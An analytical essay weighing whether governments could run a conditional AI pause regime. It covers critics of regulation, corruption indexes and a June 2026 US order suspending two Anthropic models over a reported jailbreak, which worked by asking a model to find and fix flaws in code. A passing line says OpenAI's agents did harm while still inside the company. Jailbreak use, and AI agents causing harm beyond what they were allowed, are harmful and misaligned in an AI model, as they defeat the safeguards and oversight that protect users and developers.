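A badly run regime could make AI more dangerous than if governments had left it alone, though some failures would change very little. If a trigger never goes off, officials have wasted their time, but companies carry on much as they would have anyway. The argument against a flawed regime therefore depends on how it would do harm, and most of the evidence for that is predictions and comparisons with other industries.

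Some objections show only that a regime might be useless. Ibrahim (2026), in *Half the public wants to pause AI*, asks why anyone should assume that regulators can measure catastrophic risk better than AI companies, which struggle to do it themselves. Perhaps they can't, but even a regulator with no better tests than the company would have no commercial reason to understate the risk.

### Box-ticking and brain drain

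Regulation could waste safety workers' time. 1a3orn (2023), in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, argues this through short invented stories. In one, Alice works on an AI company's safety team and suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard checks missed. But the model is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. The regulator won't approve it until the company fixes this, so her manager tells her to work only on that.

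This is plausible, but Alice had already spent two months investigating her suspicion without finding anything, and her manager's boss had lost patience. Without the law, the company might well have moved her to a commercial project. Box-ticking makes AI more dangerous only if it displaces safety work that companies would otherwise have done, and companies racing each other already have reasons to cut that work.

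A halt could also give less careful developers the lead. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose 2023) argues that governments would probably adopt a pause covering only some Western countries, not the one advocates would design. Belrose, an AI researcher, expects the least safety-conscious researchers to join labs based outside the pause, perhaps remotely. He also expects illegal labs to train models on computers abroad and governments outside the pause to invest heavily to get ahead. In a similar scenario by 1a3orn, the United States bans advanced AI, and within four years the world is back where it started, except that the leading countries care less about safety.

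Something slightly similar happened in June 2026. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Anthropic said that rival systems already had the vulnerability that prompted the order. If so, the order took customers away from one company without removing the danger.

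A halt that lapses if rivals don't follow would limit this kind of damage. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a plan in which one company stops training, moves its staff to safety work and products, and starts again if its rivals don't follow. A government could write the same condition into law. But Irving points out that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing others, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence. Ministers may be no better at judging that evidence or acting on it.

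### Armies and concentrated power

Governments might restrict AI development by private companies while their own armed forces continue it. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that politicians have little reason to care about harm that occurs abroad or after their term ends, but strong reasons to want better weapons than their rivals have. As a precedent, Tabarrok cites nuclear technology, which governments regulated strictly for civilian use while they raced to build bombs.

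Tabarrok also describes what happened to the US National Environmental Policy Act, which the environmental movement won at the height of its influence around 1970. The act makes agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The oil and gas industry later obtained exemptions, but solar and wind farms did not, so a law meant to protect the environment now slows down clean energy. An AI law might likewise end up exempting defence contractors but not small safety labs. In another of 1a3orn's stories, the regulator approves large amounts of compute for weapons companies, whose applications look familiar, and rejects a harmless safety experiment.

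One reply to Tabarrok was that leaving AI unregulated would not stop governments from building it. Defence ministries are already interested in AI companies, so anyone who fears military AI should want a rule that covers it. This is a good answer to the argument for having no rules, but it doesn't help much if legislatures exempt the military, because the rule would then slow down only the companies.

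The power to stop AI development could itself be dangerous. Belrose would oppose a worldwide pause even if it were achievable, and thinks the global institutions needed to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, also responding to Tabarrok, wrote that strict regulation has a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments turn out worse than companies at making AI safe.

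Wei Dai, another participant in that discussion, had arguably lived under totalitarianism and shared the fear of it. But Dai thought that advanced AI would itself make totalitarianism more likely, and that a pause would give people time to prevent it. Both could be right, since a government that controls AI development and a company that owns the most capable AI would each have unusual power over everyone else. 1a3orn also imagines companies gaining such power, after licensing rules shut down freely available models and leave three companies producing half of everything made in the United States.

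### Halts that never end

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, warns that governments could keep extending a temporary pause, and compares such a pause to Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. Germany announced the moratorium in 2011 as a three-month measure and closed its last reactors in 2023.

A halt could also become permanent without anyone declaring it. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its requirements until new nuclear plants were no longer worth building. An AI agency could do the same by repeatedly requiring one more test.

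Losing investors might make it harder to restart AI development after a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI has progressed so quickly mainly because investment has kept growing, and that investors are easily scared off. If they withdrew their money, only slow improvements in computer chips would drive progress, so a pause would probably turn into a long slump.

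In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) finds the fear of a permanent AI pause baffling, and compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put the fire out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. The nuclear examples partly count against her, because nuclear power was valuable too, though countries could burn coal and gas instead. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX ended, but airlines wanted their planes back and Boeing knew what it had to fix. An AI pause with no stated conditions for restarting would be more like the German nuclear pause.

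Ending a pause suddenly is also dangerous. Belrose notes that the computing power a given sum can buy has doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after a ten-year pause on new models, and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, AI could improve in a large jump, leaving little time to find and fix problems. A gradual restart would help, but Belrose doubts that politicians would manage one once the pause had become a culture war issue. The calculation assumes that governments don't control chips, but Plan A would control them.

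### Hanson and Bostrom on the cost of delay

The economist Robin Hanson's objection starts with the falling cost of AI. *AI pause regs look risky* (Hanson, 2026) estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, though the true rate could be from threefold to thirtyfold. At tenfold a year, work that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. A regime that restricts a fixed level of ability would therefore have to cover more and more companies and countries, and eventually ordinary computers. Hanson thinks it would need something close to a world government, although existing global regulators can do little more than scold and nudge.

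Hanson adds that regulation has worked best against concrete harms in slow-changing industries, and badly against vague fears in fast-changing ones. He also doubts that "pause" is the right word, because nobody seems close to a reliable way of controlling powerful AI, and a ban on building it would make it harder to learn how. A conditional regime partly avoids these last problems, since it lets development continue until examiners find something specific. It does not avoid the falling cost or, once the trigger has gone off, the same question of how the halt ends.

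The essay leaves open whether all this is a reason to reject regulation. Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies, and says the key question is how bad this one is. When a reader asked for his own answer, he replied that he thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon and that a successful AI civilisation would have high value even without humans. Both views make a regime less worthwhile to him, because it would prevent an event he thinks is unlikely and would regret less than most people would. Someone who agreed with everything he says about regulators but put the risk of extinction at 30% could reasonably support a regime.

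The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more worried about the benefits that people would lose. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing. His simplest model gives people 40 more years of life without it and 1,400 with it. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

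(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

That model compares launching now with never launching, which is not the choice a conditional regime offers. Bostrom's later models include delay, which makes the launch safer but lets more people die first. In these models, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He often favours moving quickly until developers have the capability, then pausing briefly before they fully deploy it. A conditional regime with a late trigger could produce almost exactly this pattern, so his objection is mainly to a halt that comes too early or lasts too long. He warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". One of his worries is that campaigning for a pause could polarise opinion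 so badly that institutions can no longer pass careful safety rules.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the conclusion of Bostrom's paper abhorrent, and in *Full speed ahead* (2026) he reads the paper as an argument mostly for rushing. Bostrom says that the first model is not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that he counts only the interests of people alive today. That restriction greatly affects the result. According to Barnett, Bostrom considered the same kind of question two decades earlier with future generations included, and concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it cut existential risk by one percentage point.

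### The same governments without a regime

Kokotajlo told Tabarrok in 2024 that people who want regulation know it often goes wrong. They want to try anyway because they think a world without it is "even more doomed". Kokotajlo considered regulatory capture the most likely outcome, and this had made him seriously question whether his work was helping.

Ngo dislikes arguments of this form because someone who believes everything is doomed can use them to justify almost any gamble. But a flawed regime still has to be compared with what the same flawed governments would do without one, and they would not leave AI alone. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its models in June 2026, when no conditional regime existed. Without a regime, ministers can still favour companies, buy AI weapons and improvise orders under existing law, with fewer procedures to restrain them.

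Companies would also make more of the decisions. Another reader asked Tabarrok why anyone would distrust politicians for thinking only as far as the next election and then trust companies that think about the next quarter. He replied that share prices reflect the distant future, just as a farmer about to retire looks after the soil because its condition affects the farm's sale price. But the sale price gives the farmer no reason to avoid harming the neighbours, and most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the developer. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but doubts that governments would improve them.

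Even slow, clumsy rules might prevent some accidents. A reader of Hanson's essay guessed that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race would come from foolish mistakes, which companies could avoid by taking more care with safety methods they already have. That estimate wouldn't apply if companies spent the delay on paperwork, or if the rules slowed down only the careful ones. Grace argues that badly designed rules would mostly slow AI down unintentionally, which she thinks is far better than regulating too little.

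Weak rules can also produce information. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Kokotajlo's minimum proposal was to make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do and make a written case that those systems are safe. An official who cannot judge this information can still require it, and outsiders can read it. Such a law would also give a later government a legal basis for stronger rules. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) takes a middle position, in which the government would avoid heavy regulation now while building its ability to regulate well later.

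Distrust of government can be a reason to prefer a stricter rule. A commenter on *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* agreed with Cochrane, an economist, that AI regulation would probably go badly, and therefore favoured an international pause, which needs less technical skill from officials. Kokotajlo likewise thought a simple pause would be harder to capture than a more nuanced policy. Both arguments count against a conditional regime in particular, because it relies on the kind of detailed judgement that bad governments are worst at.

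### A break-even condition

Suppose a regime that works reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by *B* percentage points, and one that fails increases it by *C*. If the regime works with probability *p*, it is worth having when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* = 10 and *C* = 2.5, the regime needs more than a 20% chance of working (2.5 / 12.5). These numbers, like those in the table, are illustrative, but they show how much the answer depends on what people assume.

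| Assumption | *B* | *C* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Failure mostly just slows AI down, as Grace expects | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Failure often brings tyranny or worse safety work, as Ngo fears | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| AI is very dangerous and a regime prevents much of the danger | 30 | 2.5 | 8% |
| The total risk is 10% and a regime halves it | 5 | 2.5 | 33% |
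| The total risk is 1% and a regime removes all of it | 1 | 2.5 | 71% |

The formula treats every failure as harmful. If there is a 50% chance that the regime does nothing, the starting example needs only a 10% chance of success to break even. The chance of harm is then 40%, and 0.1 × 10 = 0.4 × 2.5. Many of the failures in earlier sections were of this kind, such as a clause that companies can satisfy by writing a document. They can still cause harm, because a company that has passed an empty test may persuade its customers, and itself, that a dangerous model is safe.

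Delay also does harm even when the regime works. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Barnett pointed out that about 0.7% of people die each year, and argued that a one-year pause must reduce the risk by at least that much to be worthwhile for people alive now. This assumes that advanced AI would have prevented those deaths. If the halt does *D* percentage points of harm whether or not the regime works, the condition becomes *p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*B* + *C*), and a one-year halt raises the required chance of success from 20% to about 26%. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year halt at the right moment would give half the benefit of a ten-year halt. If a ten-year halt doubles *B* to 20 but raises *D* to 7, the required chance is 42%. A short halt is therefore easier to justify to people who care mainly about those alive today, while anyone who gives great weight to future generations can mostly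 ignore *D*.

Barnett and Kokotajlo agreed that, on this view, a one-year pause would have to improve the odds by more than roughly 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Kokotajlo expected an improvement of at least ten points. Barnett put the whole risk at not much more than 10%, so he found it hard to believe that any policy could reduce it by that much. Most of this disagreement is about how dangerous AI is and how much safety research could achieve in a year, so better government would not settle it. Nor would better government settle disagreements over Hanson's low estimate of extinction risk or Grace's belief that too little regulation is far worse than too much. Bostrom's decision to count only existing people is a value judgment.

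The disagreements about government are over *p* and *C*. People disagree about whether safety rules turn into paperwork, whether armed forces get exemptions, whether officials would abuse the power to stop a company, and whether they would ever lift a halt. Evidence about how governments behave can change people's minds on these questions. It will matter most to people who think the risk is moderate, because almost any regime is worth trying at the highest risk in the table and almost none is at the lowest.

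Better government does not always lower the figure. A more honest government should raise *p* and reduce *C*. A more capable one raises *p* if leaders use that capacity well, but it can also raise *C*, because a state that can find and shut down any AI project within hours can do much more damage than one that has to ask developers whether they have stopped.

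## Would falling corruption show that a regime is achievable?

Falling corruption would be fairly weak evidence that a conditional regime is becoming achievable. The standard indexes are slow to reflect change, and they average over a whole country, while an AI regime would depend on a few offices. Scores can also improve because junior officials take fewer bribes, even if ministers and large companies keep exchanging favours.

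### Three measures of corruption

Bribes are secret, so nobody can count them, and the main indexes rely on the opinions of people in a position to know. The best known is the Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) from Transparency International, a campaign group. It combines 13 surveys and expert ratings, and scores a country only if at least three of them cover it. According to Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note*, the group takes the country's rating from each source, subtracts the source's baseline average, divides by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings varied), multiplies by 20 and adds 45. It then averages the results across the sources. Scores run from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean).

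The index covers bribery, diversion of public money, nepotism in the civil service and capture of the state by narrow interests. According to Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI*, it leaves out money laundering, corruption between private companies and ordinary people's direct experiences of corruption.

The World Bank's Control of Corruption indicator covers more than 200 economies and gives a 90% confidence interval for each score. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) count a change as significant only if a country's intervals for the two years do not overlap. By that test, about 7% of economies improved between 2004 and 2024 and 6% got worse, averaged over the Bank's six governance indicators. The test is strict, so it will miss some real changes, but most countries' governance did not change enough in twenty years to pass it.

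V-Dem, a research project run from the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts on each country detailed questions. A statistical model adjusts for experts who are harsher or less consistent, and produces a range of uncertainty. V-Dem asks separately about ministers, legislators, judges and other public employees. Its question about how routinely ministers grant favours in return for bribes is more relevant to an AI regime than any national average.

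Agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than it seems because their sources overlap. V-Dem's ratings feed into both of the others, and the World Bank's measure also uses most of the CPI's remaining sources or closely related ones. A single source can also affect a country's score a good deal. In the 2025 CPI, a survey by the consultancy PERC gave the United States 37 points, while S&P Global's rating gave it 85. Without PERC's survey, the American score would have been 68 instead of 64. The World Bank stopped using that survey in 2025 because it did not meet the Bank's standards for comparing countries.

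### Ten years of scores

The scores below come from Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2015* and *CPI 2025 Ranking Table*. The 2015 table has no standard errors, but it lists every source's rating, so anyone can calculate the errors by the method used in 2025. The last column combines the two years' errors.

| Country | 2015 | 2025 | Change | 90% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
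| United States | 76 | 64 | −12 | ± 5.5 |
| China | 37 | 43 | +6 | ± 3.2 |
| United Kingdom | 81 | 70 | −11 | ± 3.7 |
| Germany | 81 | 77 | −4 | ± 4.1 |
| France | 70 | 66 | −4 | ± 4.1 |
| Hungary | 51 | 40 | −11 | ± 3.5 |
| Estonia | 70 | 76 | +6 | ± 3.0 |

The changes for the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Hungary and Estonia exceed the margin. Those for Germany and France are too close to the margin to judge, because rounding the scores could put them on either side of it.

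The margins of error are probably too narrow, because Transparency International in effect calculates them as if its 13 sources were all the sources there could be. If the sources are treated as a sample instead, the American margin rises to about 9 points and the Chinese margin to about 5, but the same five changes still exceed their margins.

The individual sources mostly show the same changes. Eight of them rated the United States in both years, and seven of those ratings fell. Seven rated China in both years, and all seven ratings rose. The starting year matters more for China, which had already reached 40 in 2016, so half of its gain came in a single year. For the United States, DW's *2025 Corruption Index flags drops in Western nations* (2026) reported a fall of 10 points because it counted from 2016.

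On the most widely used measure, the two countries whose cooperation matters most have moved in opposite directions, and the one that improved is still 21 points behind the other.

### Why general honesty might matter

The best argument for watching corruption is that it can show whether leaders will uphold a rule that hurts them personally. A president who lets prosecutors investigate a party donor has done so. Halting the donor's AI model would hurt the president in a similar way, though probably much more. Leaders who have never accepted even the smaller harm seem unlikely to halt the model.

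Honest agencies are also harder to buy, because an inspector with honest colleagues is more likely to get caught.

Countries that have become less corrupt have often adopted rules and built institutions that an AI regulator would need. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026) credits South Korea's progress partly to protection for whistleblowers and tougher rules of conduct for officials. It links long-term gains in Estonia and similar countries to professional civil services and stronger oversight bodies. Countries that enforce full disclosure of campaign donations average 68 on the index, compared with 31 for countries that require none. A minister who wants to protect a donor's company will find it easier where nobody knows who the donors are, though these averages don't show that disclosure reduces corruption, because the countries differ in many other ways.

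### Old news about the wrong people

The scores lag behind events. One of the ratings behind the 2025 scores for the United States, Britain, Germany and France covers January 2022 to January 2024. Transparency International published the index in February 2026 and acknowledged that its American data did not yet fully reflect the events of 2025. Anyone who used the index then to judge the Trump administration was relying partly on opinions about the Biden administration. The World Bank's indicator also lags. Its 2026 update mostly reflects 2025, according to MCC, an American aid agency that uses the figures to choose which countries to fund. When a source has no new data, the Bank reuses its old rating.

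An aid agency can tolerate this delay. It would be much harder to tolerate for anyone deciding whether governments can be trusted with AI, because a case like Astra can be over within a month.

Another problem is that CPI scores are national averages. A few hundred examiners, lawyers and senior officials might run the American part of an AI regime, and the country's score might be the same whether all of them were corrupt or all were unusually honest. A country with a mediocre score could therefore still have an excellent AI agency, which is somewhat reassuring about China.

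### Petty bribes and access money

In *China's Gilded Age* (2020), the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang divides corruption into four types by who takes part and whether officials steal or trade favours.

| | Theft | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Junior officials | Petty theft: a policeman extorts money from a driver | Speed money: a business pays a clerk to hurry a permit |
| Political elites | Grand theft: a minister siphons off public funds | Access money: a company rewards a leader for a valuable privilege |

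Ang argues that China brought theft and petty bribery under better control from the late 1990s, partly by modernising how the state handled its money, while access money grew. Companies paid for cheap land, contracts and credit, and leaders shared in the profits. Ang's definition of access money also includes legal ways of buying influence, such as campaign donations and lobbying, which are more familiar in the United States.

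An index that combines the types can hide this kind of shift. Suppose experts score each type from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst. A country starts with 6 for petty theft, 6 for speed money, 5 for grand theft and 4 for access money, a total of 21. Ten years later the scores are 2, 3, 3 and 8. The total is now 16, so corruption appears to have fallen by about a quarter, although the score for access money has doubled.

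Some of the CPI's sources cover capture by private interests, so the index reflects some access money, but its scores show that the worry is reasonable. The United Arab Emirates scored 69 in 2025, above both France and the United States, even though Transparency International itself reports that people with political connections there can influence policy and contracts. Vietnam rose from 31 in 2015 to 41 in 2025, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* notes that Transparency International credited the country with "effective management of petty corruption".

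An AI regime is vulnerable mainly to access money, because the few leading developers are rich and a senior politician makes the decision they care about. Bribes to clerks would matter little. A country could eliminate bribery from its driving tests without changing how its president treats the owner of an AI company.

### China's campaign: clean-up or purge?

Xi Jinping began a campaign against corruption soon after becoming party leader in late 2012, and it continues. The Communist Party's disciplinary bodies punished about 889,000 people in 2024. In October 2025 the authorities announced that the party had expelled nine senior military officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. The law firm Steptoe reports that a campaign called Sky Net 2025 brought back 782 fugitives from abroad, and that prosecutors took senior bankers to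 court. China's CPI score stayed at 43.

A campaign like this can punish real corruption and still be a purge if the leader chooses which corrupt officials to punish. Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu studied who was investigated in the campaign's early years and concluded that it was largely a sincere effort to fight corruption. But they also found that officials with personal ties to Xi Jinping seemed to be exempt, while ties to other members of the party's top committee gave no protection.

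There is also evidence that the campaign reduced access money. Ting Chen and James Kung (2019), in *Busting the "Princelings"*, examined more than a million land sales by local governments. Companies linked to members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, had paid less than half what other buyers paid for comparable land. They estimated that corruption fell by about a third to two fifths in provinces that central inspectors visited or where Xi had installed a new party secretary. So the improvement in China extended beyond petty bribes to the exchanges between companies and leaders that Ang thinks matter most.

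Together, the two findings suggest that Beijing could probably halt an AI company whose patrons were out of favour. It is much less clear that it would halt one close to Xi, which is the case that would worry a treaty partner. Transparency International warns that top-down anti-corruption campaigns without independent courts or a free press are easy to reverse and open to selective enforcement. An official who has seen colleagues purged may also hesitate to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous.

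### American enforcement since 2025

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it a crime for American companies, and many foreign ones, to bribe officials abroad. On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new cases under the act for 180 days, with some exceptions, and to review existing ones. He argued in the order that enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

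New guidelines ended the pause in June 2025. They directed prosecutors to concentrate on bribery connected with drug cartels, bribery that took business from American companies, threats to national security and serious misconduct, and they required senior officials to approve new investigations. Some enforcement followed. In November 2025 the telecoms company Tigo Guatemala agreed to pay about $118 million to resolve a bribery case. But Transparency International U.S.'s *Transparency International Release Latest Corruption Perceptions Index* (2026) says that the government also cut the resources for enforcing the act, and that officials were using their discretion "to politically determine winners and losers".

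Foreign bribery does not count towards the CPI, so none of this affects the American score, but it may be better evidence about AI than the score is. The government paused enforcement of a law against rich companies because their foreign rivals did not face the same restriction, and AI developers would make the same argument against a halt. A defender of the pause in enforcement could answer that prosecutors had gone too far, and that a government can care about competitiveness in bribery cases and still take a catastrophe seriously. That is possible, but AI developers' lobbyists would know that the argument had worked before.

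Enforcement at home also weakened. In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop a bribery case against Eric Adams, then the mayor of New York, partly because it was distracting him from helping with immigration enforcement. Several prosecutors resigned rather than comply. The judge dismissed the case in April but wrote that the department appeared to have struck a bargain with Adams, which both denied. If there was a bargain, it involved no money, so an index of perceived bribery might not register it.

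Some European governments have also been reluctant to strengthen anti-corruption law. The EU agreed its first Anti-Corruption Directive in December 2025, but Transparency International reports that Italy and other members weakened it, and that Italy blocked a requirement that members make abuse of office a crime.

### Clean-ups in Hong Kong and Georgia

Hong Kong and Georgia show that corruption can fall quickly. Hong Kong's police ran organised bribery rings in the early 1970s. In 1973 Peter Godber, a chief superintendent under investigation for unexplained wealth, fled to Britain. Public protests followed, and in February 1974 the governor set up an Independent Commission Against Corruption, which broke up most of the rings within a few years. In October 1977 some police officers stormed the commission's offices, and the governor responded with a partial amnesty for offences committed before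 that year. Complaints to the commission about police officers fell from 1,443 in 1974 to 446 in 2007. The drop probably understates the improvement, since people are more willing to complain when they trust the body receiving the complaint. Hong Kong scored 76 on the CPI in 2025, the same as Australia.

Georgia moved even faster. After the Rose Revolution of November 2003, the new government dismissed the entire traffic police, about 16,000 people, and hired a smaller, better-paid force. Georgia's score on the CPI's old ten-point scale rose from 1.8 in 2003 to 3.9 in 2008. Transparency International did not design that scale for comparing years, but surveys of ordinary people support the result. In 2010, only about 3% of Georgians who had dealt with public services reported paying a bribe in the previous year.

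Georgia's experience also fits Ang's distinction. Bribes to police officers almost disappeared, while critics accused the same government of extracting money from businesses and pressuring judges. The country's score was 57 in 2016 and 50 in 2025, though only six sources rated it in 2025 and they disagreed widely. Transparency International now describes proposals there to ban opposition parties and tighten political control over the civil service, police and courts.

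Both places had only about four million people, and both began improving after a public crisis, under leaders who owed little to the old system. Improvement is usually slower. Seychelles, one of the biggest improvers on the modern index, gained 16 points between 2012 and 2025, or about 1.2 a year. At that pace, the United States would need about ten years to regain its 2015 score. China would need about 17 years to reach the current US score, or 35 at its own pace over the past decade.

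AI forecasts mostly allow less time than that. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and colleagues, had AI far surpassing humans by about the end of 2027. In their later Plan A scenario, governments halt development in 2029. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 expected slower progress. Their combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but it predates three years of rapid progress. If 2047 is right, both countries have time for an improvement like that of Seychelles. On the Plan A schedule, only an improvement like Georgia's would be fast enough, and the indexes might not reflect it until after the decision.

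### How much should anyone update?

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a conditional regime is achievable. Suppose also that corruption would fall measurably in both the United States and China in 60% of the worlds where a regime is achievable, and in 30% of the worlds where it is not. All three numbers are illustrative. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, a regime is achievable in 100, and corruption falls in 60 of those. It also falls in 270 of the other 900. Someone who sees corruption fall should therefore believe that a regime is achievable with probability

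60 / (60 + 270) ≈ 18%.

The probability nearly doubles but stays low, because in most worlds where corruption falls, a regime still fails. The 30% figure is high because corruption can appear to fall due to a purge or because clerks stop taking bribes, and an honest government may still lack the skill or the will to halt an AI model.

The American score has dropped by 12 points, so corruption has not fallen in at least one of the two countries. That outcome occurs in 40 of the 100 achievable worlds and 630 of the others, so the estimate should go down from 10% to about 6%.

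Seeing the improvement in both the CPI and the World Bank's indicator, rather than in just one, should raise the 18% estimate only a little, because the two indexes share most of their sources. If they were independent and equally informative, the estimate would rise to about 31%.

A better sign would be one that rarely appears where a regime would fail. One candidate is that courts the leader does not control convict the leader's own allies or donors. Suppose this happens in both countries in 30% of worlds where a regime is achievable and 5% of worlds where it is not. Seeing it would raise the estimated chance that a regime is achievable from 10% to 40%, while not seeing it would lower that chance only to about 8%. The evidence would be stronger if the convictions survived a change of government. The party controls China's courts, so the nearest equivalent there might be a case against someone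 close to Xi.

Convictions like this can occur while a country's score is poor or falling. A French court sentenced former president Nicolas Sarkozy to five years in prison in September 2025, after a decade in which France's score had slipped. Ukraine scores only 36, but Transparency International takes the country's recent scandals and convictions as a sign that its new anti-corruption bodies are working. Ukrainians also defended those bodies against political pressure in 2025. Someone who watched only the index could mistake the exposure of corruption for an increase in corruption.

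Evidence about access money would also be more informative than a change in the overall score. Examples would be an improvement in V-Dem's ratings of ministers, or enforced limits on political donations and on officials' later jobs with the companies they regulate. A large penalty against a strategically important company would be better evidence, especially if its foreign rivals faced no similar penalty, because a leader who halted an AI model would also have to accept putting a company at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

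## How ready are governments now?

No government was ready to run a conditional AI safety regime in late 2026, though several could do parts of the job. Britain had skilled examiners but no power to stop a model. The United States forced a company's two best models out of use within a few hours, but had never explained what would lead it to do so. The EU had the most comprehensive law, and China's government had the fewest limits on giving orders.

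A corruption score would reveal none of this, but outsiders can find most of it in public documents. Six questions, one for each task, cover the main points:

1. Independent triggers: has a public body defined a danger sign that forces somebody to act, without leaving the definition to the companies?
2. Staff and access: can the government's own examiners test a model before release, even if the developer objects?
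3. Power to halt: does the law let officials stop the training or release of a dangerous model?
4. Equal treatment: do officials apply the same rule to companies they like and companies they don't?
5. Survival: have the rules outlasted a change of government?
6. Conditions for lifting: did the government publish, before any halt, what would end it?

A government could do well on most of these and still be unwilling to order a halt when one became necessary. Equal treatment comes closest to measuring political will, because it shows whether leaders will act against their friends' interests. It is also the hardest to judge, since it requires comparing two similar cases involving different companies.

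### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The nearest thing to a real halt began on Friday 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an export control directive at 5:21 that afternoon that barred all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But Fable had hundreds of millions of users, and Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check their nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown within seven hours.

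The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Officials had told Anthropic about a possible "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. This essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws. According to the company, other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

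*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that Anthropic had handled the government's concerns recklessly and lost its trust. A regulator can reasonably take this into account, since a developer that dismisses a small flaw may also dismiss a large one. But the government had not told companies what response it expected, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fell short of a standard or merely annoyed officials.

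On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew all the controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* carries a Reuters account of the letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases, and to report malicious activity. None of this shows that the jailbreak had stopped working. The promises also covered future models, so Anthropic had committed to more cooperation with the government than before the halt.

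The government decided quickly and a very large company obeyed the same evening, both of which people usually expect to be hard. The government's preparation was much worse. In the weeks before Fable's launch, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. The government then acted on what Anthropic believes is a single report of a jailbreak, and nobody has explained publicly how officials weighed that report against the earlier tests.

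The legal power was also narrower than the result suggests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, calls it an escalation in the use of export controls. These controls govern who may receive a technology, so a ban on foreign users would not have stopped Anthropic from training a more dangerous successor with American staff. The government would need a different law for a model that could do harm while it was still inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did that summer.

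It is harder to say whether the order was fair. *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the restrictions surprised analysts and technology experts. Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. In February the Defense Department had moved to label it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although by Anthropic's account it could find the same flaws. But OpenAI had to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, that same month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers". OpenAI, however, received a request rather than an order. Published criteria would have let anyone check whether the difference was justified.

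### The White House Accord

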